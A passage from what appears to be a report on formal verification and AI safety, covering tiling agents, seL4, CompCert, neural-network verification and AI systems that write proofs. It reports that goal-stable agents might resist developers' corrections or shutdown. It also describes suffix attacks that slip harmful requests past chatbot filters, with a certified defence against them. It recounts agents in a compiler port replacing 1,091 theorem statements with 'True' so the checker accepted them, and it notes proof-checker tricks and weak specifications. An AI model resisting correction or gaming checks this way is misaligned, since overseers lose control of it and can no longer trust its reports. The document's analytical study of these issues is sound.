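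Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation has no later decisions to trust. A more realistic agent chooses separately in each situation, and its choices can trap it in a worse outcome. Suppose an agent must press a green or a red button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It receives 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, so it can end up with 5 dollars instead of 10. To prove that such an agent tiles, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never falls into these traps, and they admit that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. They then try more detailed assumptions. They call all these results mathematical sketches that are still a long way from offering significant practical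 advice.

The result also shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. It may still be indifferent, and so might modify itself anyway.

### Explicit goals and trained networks

Every theorem about goal stability so far assumes an agent with an explicit goal. In work on the Löbian obstacle, the goal is a statement, G, in the language of a theory, and in the work of Demski and colleagues it is a utility function that the agent maximises exactly. A trained network has no such explicit goal. An engineer could try to show from its internal workings that it behaves like an agent with a certain goal, but that would be an empirical claim, only as certain as the method used to establish it. Any conclusion about the network drawn by then applying a theorem would inherit that uncertainty.

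Even a network that closely approximates a utility maximiser may sometimes choose the second-best action, and a theorem about exact maximisers does not rule out that this action alters the network's goals. To cover real networks, researchers would need theorems that bound the damage done by small departures from exact maximisation.

These theorems also concern agents that decide whether to modify themselves. A frontier model's parameters change mainly because its developers train it further, and training does not depend on the model's approval. A theorem that an agent would not choose to change its goals therefore does not rule out that training will change them. Proving that training preserves a goal would require a theory of how training produces goals, which nobody has.

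Goal stability would also have a drawback in a system with the wrong goal, because an agent that protects its goals from its own errors may also protect them from its developers' corrections. Demski and colleagues treat this as another case of trust. They would like an AI system not to want to interfere when people decide to modify it or shut it down, which requires it to trust them.

### MIRI's programme and its change of strategy

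The work on successors was part of a wider programme. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, listed Vingean reflection as one of four problems in designing highly reliable agents. The others were realistic world models, decision theory, and logical uncertainty, which logical induction addresses. The agenda also covered designs that tolerate error and the problem of specifying what people value. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand these subjects before anyone built a superhuman AI, and for years they could hope that they had a long time to do it.

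MIRI publicly scaled back that hope. In 2017 it shifted much of its effort to new lines of research, most of which it kept private. In December 2020 it reported that this push had largely failed, because Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it the main effort. In January 2024 it announced that policy work and public communication would probably take priority over research. It still planned to support some technical work, but it had become more pessimistic about such work succeeding in time unless policy gave researchers more years. Later that year the members of its agent foundations team left to continue as independent researchers, and MIRI cited rapid AI progress as a reason for the split.

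This judgement is significant evidence on whether proofs can arrive in time because it comes from the organisation that had most wanted the mathematics to succeed, though it is the view of a small group. It concerned technical alignment research in general, and the research that MIRI declared a failure in 2020 did not include the work on tiling agents. MIRI also did not conclude that developers should rely on tests. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than humans until people understand far better what they are building.

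### What theorems can settle about timing

The theorems of Turing, Gödel, Rice and Löb rule out a verifier that correctly judges every program, and a consistent theory of the relevant kind that proves its own reliability. No future discovery will change this, so plans that depend on either will fail however much time researchers have. The theorems don't rule out plans that need only a proof about one well-chosen system, but they also don't show how long such a proof would take.

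There is no general mathematical method for estimating how long it will take to find a proof. No formula can give an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof for every provable statement of arithmetic. If one could, a computer could try every proof up to that length and determine whether a statement was provable, which logicians have shown no algorithm can do for all statements. Fermat's last theorem fits on one line, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Estimates of when useful safety proofs might arrive therefore have to be based on how much time and labour comparable proofs have taken, and how quickly machines are reducing both.

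## The record of verified software and verified neural networks

### What it cost to prove a kernel correct

The best-documented large proof about working software is for seL4, a *microkernel* that a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, built and verified between 2005 and 2009. A microkernel is the part of an operating system that has to run with full control of the processor. It divides memory among programs, passes messages between them and limits what each can access. A fault in it can undermine every program that runs on it, so verifying a microkernel is more worthwhile than verifying most code.

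The team proved *functional correctness*, which means that the C code never does anything its specification rules out. They used three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation should achieve, a more detailed executable design, and the C code. For each neighbouring pair they proved *refinement*, meaning that every step in the more detailed description has a matching step in the more abstract one. Together, the two proofs show that the C code refines the abstract specification. The theorem also covers hostile programs, because the model lets a user's program do anything to the memory it can reach.

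Most of the labour went into invariants. seL4 needed more than 150, compared with one for the tank controller. One seL4 invariant is that if a permission to reply to a thread (a running strand of a program) exists, that thread is waiting for a reply. Every kernel operation has to preserve all the invariants, and many of them depend on one another. In the stage that linked the design to the abstract specification, the team spent 80 percent of its effort on invariants and 20 percent on matching the steps.

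The original seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, leaving out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. The proof was 200,000 lines long, and a proof checker confirmed all of it. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. The team spent 9 of those 20 on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 on seL4 itself. The work on seL4 itself comes to about 1.5 person-years per thousand verified lines, or 2.7 with the tools and libraries included. The team expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take 6 person-years, or about 0.8 per thousand lines.

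This is cheap for high-security software. The team put its total cost at 362 dollars per line, against an industry rule of thumb of 1,000 dollars per line for a security certificate that gives weaker assurance. But it is very expensive compared with ordinary software. At 1.5 person-years per thousand lines, a million lines would take 1,500 person-years, and few people can do the work. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

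The effort of verification probably also grows faster than the code, since every feature has to preserve every invariant. When the seL4 team added a single-use permission for replying to messages, the change affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort. By contrast, a small operation that interacted little with the rest took a day to write and less than a week to verify. A German project tried to prove the functional correctness of Hyper-V, Microsoft's much larger system for running several operating systems on one machine, but gave up and verified a small idealised version.

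Some later work took much less effort because it could build on the first proof. Showing that seL4 stops programs from altering data without permission took only 7.4 person-months, since the team could reason about the abstract specification and use refinement to extend the result to the code. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that the proofs had passed a million lines and covered more properties and several types of processor. They still depended on details such as the memory addresses of each device, so they held for only 5 of the 29 hardware platforms on which seL4 ran. Engineers then rewrote them to hold for ranges of such details. According to conference abstracts published by seL4 (2025), this raised the verified share of Arm platforms from 13 to 90 percent in a year, and one new platform needed no work from proof engineers.

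Other projects have needed less labour. Fisher and colleagues collected the figures in the table below. Where the original publication did not separate code from proof, the table gives the sum. The person-years include writing the code, but the seL4 figure excludes the 9 person-years spent on tools.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (microkernel) | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 |
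| CompCert (C compiler) | 42,000 with proof | – | 3 |
| FSCQ (file system) | 24,000 with proof | – | under 5 |
| certiKOS (hypervisor) | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| RockSalt (browser sandbox) | 100 | 10,000 | under 2 |
| Nucleus (memory manager) | 6,000 with proof | – | 0.75 |
| Quark (web browser) | 5,500 with proof | – | 0.5 |

The line counts for seL4 are later than its effort figure, so dividing effort by lines understates the work the proof took per line. Of the seven, Fisher and colleagues regard only seL4 and CompCert as more than research prototypes. They suggest that CompCert took less work partly because its specification is short, requiring only that the machine code behave as the source program does. Nobody has found an equally brief statement of what a kernel should do. A compiler also works in separate passes, each of which can have its own proof.

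One of their lessons is to write the code and the proof together, because verifying an existing program is harder. The verifiers have to reconstruct why it works, and the original programmers may have made choices that make it hard to prove correct. All this work was done when people wrote nearly all such proofs, and AI systems that write proofs may reduce the effort a good deal.

### How the verified code held up

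Before the verification of seL4's C code was properly under way, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in the code. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typing errors, misread specifications or missed updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened it to attack. In one place, the code tested for zero where the hardware used 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting.

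The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a departure from the specification in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. It also reports that people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. The project is describing its own product, but it runs hundreds of tests on every change, and the contrast between its verified and unverified code is hard to explain unless the proof made a difference.

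Outsiders have tested CompCert more systematically. Xavier Leroy, at the French research institute INRIA, built this compiler and proved that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random valid programs to find errors in C compilers. If several compilers translate the same program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler must be wrong. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

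CompCert was among them, but its bugs were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. The middle part, where the other compilers all had errors, had none. After Leroy's team fixed the front end, Yang and colleagues tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations. This is probably the fairest comparison in the record, since it put verified and unverified compilers through the same tests.

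### Red teams against a drone and a helicopter

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried verified software on vehicles in a programme called HACMS. It hired professional hackers as a *red team*, a group that attacks a system to test it. The hackers had six weeks with each version and access to all the documents and source code. They could not touch the vehicle, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

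At the start, the red team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to a small commercial quadcopter in flight, disconnect its operator and fly it themselves. Researchers then rewrote much of its software in a language that rules out common memory errors, and proved that the new system would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. The red team could not break into this version in six weeks.

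In the next phase, the researchers ran seL4 on one of the quadcopter's computers and used it to separate the critical software from an unverified Linux system that handled the camera. They did much the same with an unmanned Boeing helicopter. This time the red team started with full administrator rights over Linux. They destroyed the camera software, in one trial while the quadcopter was in the air, but could not break out of the Linux partition or disturb the flight.

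It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and a careful redesign without any proofs might also have kept the red team out of the first version. The trial from inside Linux is more informative, because Fisher and colleagues could say beforehand which theorem should stop the attack. The trial also shows a way to use untrusted software without verifying it. A neural network could run in such a partition too, but the kernel would control only which memory and devices the network could reach. If the network had permission to send steering commands, seL4 would pass on disastrous commands as well as good ones.

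### Faults at the edge of the proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the most careful search for errors in verified systems. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree on shared data even when messages go missing or machines fail, which makes it hard to program. The study examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

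The shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment in which the code ran. Verdi's server crashed when it received only half of a client's request, because it was written to handle only requests that arrived whole. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. In another case, a client could hide a command inside a piece of data and the server would execute it. Two of the faults in IronFleet's tools were more alarming because they could make the tools accept an incorrect program as verified.

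Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for errors in the protocols, the rules the computers follow to reach agreement. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many such errors. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked, though three prototypes are a small sample.

All 16 bugs were in the trusted base, as expected, since a sound proof rules out violations of the specification anywhere else. The more useful finding is that the bugs were in a few hundred lines of connecting code, which anyone could have tested. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for those lines that detects 13 of the 16. They did not look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware, so we can't tell from the study how many faults lie deeper in the trusted base.

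The trusted base would be far larger for AI. The proofs for the verified systems depended on assumptions about networks and disks, which engineers designed and documented. A safety proof about an AI that acts in the world might need assumptions about how people, markets or living cells respond.

### What researchers prove about neural networks

Engineers train a neural network because they can't write down the rule it should follow, so there is usually no specification to verify it against. Researchers have mostly worked on *local robustness*, a property they can state without knowing the right answer. A network is locally robust at a given input if no small change to that input changes the output. For an image x and a small number ε, the network must give the same label to every image in which each pixel differs from the matching pixel of x by at most ε. Interest in this property began in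 2013, when researchers found that changes too slight for people to notice could make an accurate network mislabel a picture.

To prove robustness, a verifier has to cover every permitted change at once, and the simplest way is to replace each number in the calculation by an interval that must contain it. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works and how it can fail. Each neuron applies a *ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. From an input x, the network computes

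- a = ReLU(x + 1)
- b = ReLU(x)
- y = a − b

and it answers "yes" if y is above 0. For x = 0.5, the neurons give a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so y = 1 and the answer is "yes".

Suppose x may change by up to 0.2. Then x lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and b lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The smallest y consistent with these intervals is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. This is above 0, so the calculation proves that no permitted change can alter the answer.

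If x may change by up to 1, it lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Then a lies between 0.5 and 2.5. The input to the second neuron can be negative, so b lies between 0 and 1.5. The lower bound on y is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the proof fails even though the network is still robust. The bound combines the smallest a, which occurs at x = −0.5, with the largest b, which occurs at x = 1.5, and x cannot have both values. This happens because the method calculates the bound from separate intervals for a and b, although both depend on the same input.

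A verifier can recover the proof by splitting the problem at the point where the second neuron switches on:

- If x is 0 or more, then a = x + 1 and b = x, so y is exactly 1.
- If x is below 0, then b = 0 and y = x + 1, which is at least 0.5.

So y is never below 0.5, and the answer is always "yes".

A verifier can also avoid splitting by bounding b with a straight line. Between x = −0.5 and x = 1.5, the graph of b lies on or below the line 0.75x + 0.375, which joins its two ends. Since y = x + 1 − b, y is at least 0.25x + 0.625, which has a minimum of 0.5 on this interval. Keeping x in the formula preserves the link between the two neurons. In larger networks such lines are usually looser than here, and the best verifiers combine them with splitting.

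Loose bounds become a serious problem in deep networks because each layer starts from the errors of the one before. If every layer doubled the width of the intervals, they would be about a million times too wide after 20 layers.

### Why the worst case is hard

Splitting always works in the end, but each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved that verifying networks of ReLU neurons is *NP-complete*, so there is probably no way to avoid this growth in general. Roughly, NP-complete means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but an efficient method of finding violations in every network would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

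The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle is a list of n conditions such as "p or q or not r", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input, 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not r" becomes 1 − r. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) then equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. (Extra neurons exclude in-between inputs such as 0.5.) A verifier that could quickly prove "the output never reaches n" whenever this is true could therefore quickly recognise every puzzle with no solution. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired some flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is already this hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

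Like Rice's theorem, this result is about methods that must work for all networks, so many particular networks may still be easy to verify. Katz and colleagues verified several properties of networks with 300 ReLU neurons, built to advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. 300 neurons could have 2 to the power 300 on-off patterns, but over a limited range of inputs most neurons never switch, so the verifier can ignore most of the patterns. Programs that solve logic puzzles of the kind above show how much engineering can speed up solving an NP-complete problem. In an experiment that Fisher and colleagues describe, the best program of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine.

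The collision-avoidance networks are also unusual in having real specifications. Each network's five inputs are physical quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so engineers could specify, for instance, that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

### Competitions and certified accuracy

Researchers have compared their tools since 2020 in an annual contest called VNN-COMP. The organisers supply networks and properties, and each tool has limited time, often a few minutes, to prove each property or find a counterexample. Eight teams took part in 2024. A tool called α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds like the one above with splitting, won every year from 2021 to 2025. Most of the networks have between a few thousand and a few million parameters. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16,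 has 138 million, but some of the problems set for it allow only a few pixels to change.

These verifiers have a trusted base too. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found altered images that a network misclassified, even though a verifier had certified that no such images existed. The verifier's proof assumed exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounded its numbers.

The usual measure of progress is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness. It depends heavily on the size of the permitted change. Mark Müller and colleagues reported typical figures in 2022:

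- On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they certified about 93 percent of images when each pixel could change by 30 percent of the brightness range.
- On CIFAR-10, small colour pictures in ten classes, they certified about 63 percent when each colour value could change by 2 levels out of 255.
- With 8 levels on CIFAR-10, they certified about 35 percent. Other designs have reached about 40.

Researchers get even these results by training the networks to keep their bounds tight, much as the seL4 team wrote code with the proof in mind. This training lowers accuracy. The network certified at 8 levels correctly labelled only about 52 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with about 99 percent for the best ordinary networks.

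*Randomised smoothing* handles much larger networks. It adds random noise to thousands of copies of an image, has the network label each copy, and takes a vote. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the image could alter the result. The margin is estimated from a sample, so the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to certify 71 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of large photographs, with networks totalling more than 800 million parameters. But the guarantee covers only very small changes. The change they allowed would shift each colour value by about a third of one brightness level if spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

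Even perfect scores on these measures would leave much unproved. *Science of Safe AI* criticises such work for using narrow and artificial threats, because in practice rain, fog or changes to the scene affect camera images more than these threats do.

### Proofs about small transformers

Frontier language models are *transformers*, networks that process a sequence of words or symbols and let each position draw information from the others. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved how accurate some very small transformers were over all possible inputs. They trained 151 of them to output the largest number in a short list. In the main case, the list had four numbers from 0 to 63, so there were 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

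A computer can prove a transformer's exact accuracy by trying all 16.8 million input lists. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs, because the number of inputs grows far too quickly for this to work on larger models. They used mechanistic interpretability to find that the transformers give more weight to larger numbers in the list and then copy the number with the most weight to the output. A proof that bounds how well each step works can cover many lists at once.

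"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs usually guaranteed less accuracy. A better understanding of the network raised the accuracy that a proof could guarantee. The main obstacle was what the paper calls noise, the many small parts of the calculation with no pattern that anyone could describe. A short proof has to assume the worst about each of them, and the worst cases add up even when the real errors would mostly cancel.

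Later work extended the method to other small networks trained on mathematical tasks. Wilson Wu and colleagues, for instance, studied networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs took about a third as long to run as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. This research helps clarify what it means to understand a network, but it saves little time, and anyone could have checked these networks completely without it.

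### The gap in size

The main transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had fewer than 10,000 parameters. The leading companies mostly don't publish their models' sizes, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is more than 100 million times as many as the small transformers and about 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the verification contest. The number of possible inputs grows even faster. A model that reads 100,000 fragments of text, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10 to the power 500,000 possible inputs.

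Size matters less for properties that a designer can enforce from outside the network. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence against attackers who add characters to a harmful request to get it past a chatbot's safety filter. The defence erases fragments from the end of a request one by one, up to a fixed number, and runs the filter on every shortened version. If the filter would block the original request, the defence will block it even with that many fragments added to the end, because one of the shortened versions is the original. The proof takes a few lines and holds for a filter of any size. The guarantee depends on the filter classifying the original request as harmful, and only tests can show how often it does.

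Retraining would be less of a problem for automatic verifiers than code changes were for the seL4 team. Retraining changes nearly every parameter of a model, but if a tool could verify the old version without human help, people could run the tool again on the new one. Proofs that rest on a person's understanding of the network would have to be revised, or perhaps redone from the beginning.

### The gap in specification

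Proving that a model is honest requires a definition of honesty, which a faster verifier would not provide. Robustness cannot serve as that definition, because a model that gave the same false answer to every question would be perfectly robust.

If a model counts as honest only when everything it asserts is true, proving honesty would require a formal account of the truth about every subject the model discusses. This definition would also count an innocent mistake as a lie. It is better to define honesty as asserting only what the model believes, but then the specification has to identify beliefs among a trillion parameters, and nobody has a definition of belief precise enough for a proof. Developers could instead train a second network to classify answers as honest or dishonest, and prove that it always classifies the first network's answers as honest. The second network would then be part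 of the trusted base, and its classifications would depend on the examples used to train it.

Engineers have met a milder form of this problem with cars. They can't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so they specify how the whole vehicle must behave, for example that it must keep a minimum distance from any object. They then work out what the camera software has to achieve to meet that requirement. This works because an instrument can measure distance independently of the camera, but no such instrument exists for measuring whether a model is deceiving its user.

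The successes in software and in neural networks all began with something people could state exactly: a kernel's operations, the meaning of a C program, the largest number in a list. Where developers can state a safety requirement that exactly, such as a limit on which files an AI system may open, they can use methods that have already worked on real machines and that take a known amount of effort. Nobody has yet written down the theorem to prove for traits such as honesty or loyalty to users' interests, so the record gives no basis for estimating how long a proof would take.

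## Measurements of AI systems that write proofs

The proof for seL4's 7,500 lines of C took 11 person-years, not counting tools. If AI systems can do most of this work, developers could produce proofs for far more software, including the software that surrounds a frontier model. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much of the work AI can do, first on short programming exercises and then on a compiler and an operating system kernel.

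### A loop that needs no trust in the model

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. They call this task *vericoding*. Their procedure is a loop:

1. A script gives the model a file containing the specification, with gaps where the code and the proof belong.
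2. The model fills the gaps.
3. The script rejects the answer if it contains a known trick, such as a command that tells the proof checker to assume whatever it cannot confirm.
4. The proof checker goes through the file. If it accepts every step, the model has succeeded. Otherwise the script sends back the error messages and the model tries again, usually up to a limit of five attempts.

Because acceptance depends only on the proof, a model can be useful even if its output is careless, deceptive or usually wrong. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of producing a correct proof, 50 independent attempts have a 99.5 percent chance of producing at least one, and the checker rejects the incorrect ones. Repeated attempts are riskier with tests, because a wrong program can pass. If each wrong program had an independent 1 percent chance of passing, there would be about a 40 percent chance that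 at least one of 50 would pass.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compared finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking a proof to recognising the needle, which is much easier. He said that a proof checker can be written in 300 lines of Python. The checker must be free of faults like those in IronFleet's tools. A model that makes thousands of attempts is more likely than a person to stumble on such a fault, which is a good reason to keep the checker small.

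### A specification that a useless program meets

A checker can only confirm that a program meets the specification it is given. Suppose someone wants a sorting routine but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof takes one line, and any sound checker will accept it.

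Adding the obvious requirements to the specification still leaves gaps. If the output must be sorted and as long as the input, the program can return a row of zeros. If the output must also contain the same numbers as the input, the program can still turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 2. The specification has to require that each number appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. Even then, the program may try every possible ordering until it finds the right one, and a list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 billion billion orderings.

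*Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language in which people write only the specification, and an AI model writes the code and the proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced three verified programs in 33 minutes for an estimated 47 dollars, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and cost 1,026 dollars. GPT-6 Astra's programs ran three to four hundred times slower than Claude's. Their proofs were still valid because the specifications did not rule out slow programs.

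### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. AI models translated many of them between three formal languages: Dafny, Lean and Verus, an extension of the programming language Rust. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds hints such as loop invariants, and an automatic solver looks for the rest of the proof. In Lean, the programmer has to supply more of the argument. Nine models attempted the tasks that passed quality checks. Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. The table leaves out 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, which the paper reports separately.

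| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Tegmark, a co-author, quotes the figures in the last column, which describe what nine models can do between them. He also says that success on an older test, DafnyBench, rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. DafnyBench consists of 782 programs whose code already exists, and the model only adds the missing hints. The 68 percent was the best single model's score in June 2024, whereas the 96 percent again combines several models. The best single model in 2025 scored 89 percent, so the best model's failure rate fell from 32 to 11 percent, which is still fast progress.

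Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of the accepted answers and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations of the original. In roughly a quarter of the sample, then, the model had proved something other than what the benchmark's designers intended.

By May 2026 the Lean part of the benchmark was no longer very difficult for AI systems. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis supervised by Tegmark, Yao (2026) selected 423 Lean tasks with more reliable specifications. Under the original five-attempt procedure and without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 percent of them, barely more than the 22.5 percent GPT-5 had solved in the original study. Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, refer to its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of known mathematics. With these changes,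 it solved 60.3 percent of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0 percent within 50.

The largest gain was on 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography relies on. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 percent of these after ten calls and 87 percent after 50. The ten-call run over all 423 tasks cost about 65 dollars, or 15 cents per task, assuming the provider charges nothing for rereading earlier text.

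The 27 and 95 percent success rates in Lean, measured eight months apart, are not directly comparable, because Yao used selected tasks, ten times as many calls and a search tool. He also did not run GPT-5 in the new set-up, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a better model from that of a better procedure. But the result shows that the 2025 scores greatly understated what models could do with more help. Yao considers the benchmark effectively saturated and asks for harder problems from modern code. Another thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), uses one such test, Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete and repair proofs in an existing codebase.

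### Compilers

Performance on 100-line exercises is weak evidence of performance on systems in which thousands of definitions depend on one another. The first reports on larger proofs came from people working on compilers. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, proved one pass of the CertiCoq compiler correct. Claude Code wrote the whole proof, about 7,800 lines, in about 96 hours with human guidance. Its template was the proof of a closely related pass, which had taken experts several months.

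In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how AI agents, models that run programs and edit files on their own, moved the core of the verified C compiler CompCert from the proof checker Rocq to Lean. The original files run to 149,038 lines, and the agents had to rebuild 4,908 proofs because Rocq definitions and proofs do not work in Lean. The work took about six weeks. An expert on the team directed the agents, but only three of the expert's 1,071 interventions gave technical direction. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years, but its makers had to invent the proof, while the agents had a finished one to follow.

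In 1,091 places, the agents' first translation reduced the statement of a theorem to the single word "True", which is trivial to prove. Lean accepted the files, but other agents audited them against the original and caught the problem before the main proof work began. No theorem establishes that the finished port matches the original compiler. Wang and colleagues rely on audits and tests, including one in which both compilers produced identical intermediate code for more than 18,000 programs.

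GPT-6 Astra also spent 24 hours improving the new compiler while keeping the proof intact. Programs compiled with the improved version ran 11.7 percent faster than those compiled with the original CompCert. Optimising a verified compiler normally means paying an expert to repair the proof as well.

### A kernel in 102 days

The most impressive result so far concerns xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified its whole kernel, 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, with the help of Claude Code agents. They started from a bare idea and finished in 102 days. If both of them worked on it full time throughout, this comes to less than 0.6 person-years, about a twentieth of the effort spent on seL4's own proof, for a kernel of similar size. (The estimate leaves out the cost of running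 the agents.)

The proof is about the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It covers several processors running at once, interrupts, and power failures at any moment. One theorem states what the system may print when a user types certain commands. For example, if the user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

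Apart from bug fixes, xv6 needed only minor changes, even though it was not designed for verification and Fisher and colleagues had found existing programs harder to verify. Maintenance also took less work. Every change to the source code altered addresses and instructions throughout the compiled kernel, and each time an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. Some changes to seL4 required months of expert work, though they were deeper than most of the bug fixes in xv6.

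The proofs are very long. The xv6 development has about 1.6 million lines, or about 240 lines of proof per line of kernel code, compared with about 27 for the original seL4 proof. People do not have to read the proofs, but computers have to check them, which takes 81 minutes for xv6. The ratio of proof to code can also rise as a system grows. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Its ratio rose from 45 lines of proof per line of C to 75, and the proof grew fastest where the developers had added optimisations.

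Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to do much of the thinking. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found the agents effective at finishing proofs but poor at inventing abstractions. Left alone, the agents described every file system operation in terms of raw disk blocks, and they made progress only after the researchers forced them to define files and directories. Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, so the researchers discarded its work and started again with more precise instructions. Both researchers are experts in operating systems and verification, so their 102 days are a poor guide to what an ordinary software team could do.

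In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that in five weeks, using consumer AI subscriptions, he directed agents in work ranging from application code through a verified compiler to the design of a processor. He says that no person reviewed the proofs. Because this is his own account of his own project, it deserves less weight until others have examined what his theorems state.

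### What machine-checked mathematics adds

Mathematicians use the same proof checkers, and AI has advanced even faster on mathematical problems. According to Bursuc and colleagues, the best systems of mid-2024 solved about half of miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in formal language. In August 2025 a system called Seed-Prover solved 99.6 percent, and together with a geometry program it solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

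In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced with AI. According to Wang and colleagues, one of them reports a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and includes a version in Lean. Many of the other manuscripts, but not all, also have formal proofs. When there is a formal proof, a mathematician mainly has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem. Otherwise, the result remains unverified until someone checks the whole argument.

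These results make it less plausible that difficulty finding proofs will hold verification back for long. They are much weaker evidence about whether writing specifications will. A theorem in number theory can often be stated in one line, and Lean's library already defines most of the terms. The xv6 team, by contrast, had to define disks, interrupts and power cuts before it could state what it wanted to prove.

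### The specification bottleneck

Even when proofs take little effort, people still have to write specifications and make sure they are right. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that checking specifications is now the central bottleneck, because only the user can judge whether a specification is right. If specifications account for a fifth of a project's effort, then even proofs that take no effort can reduce the total by at most a factor of five.

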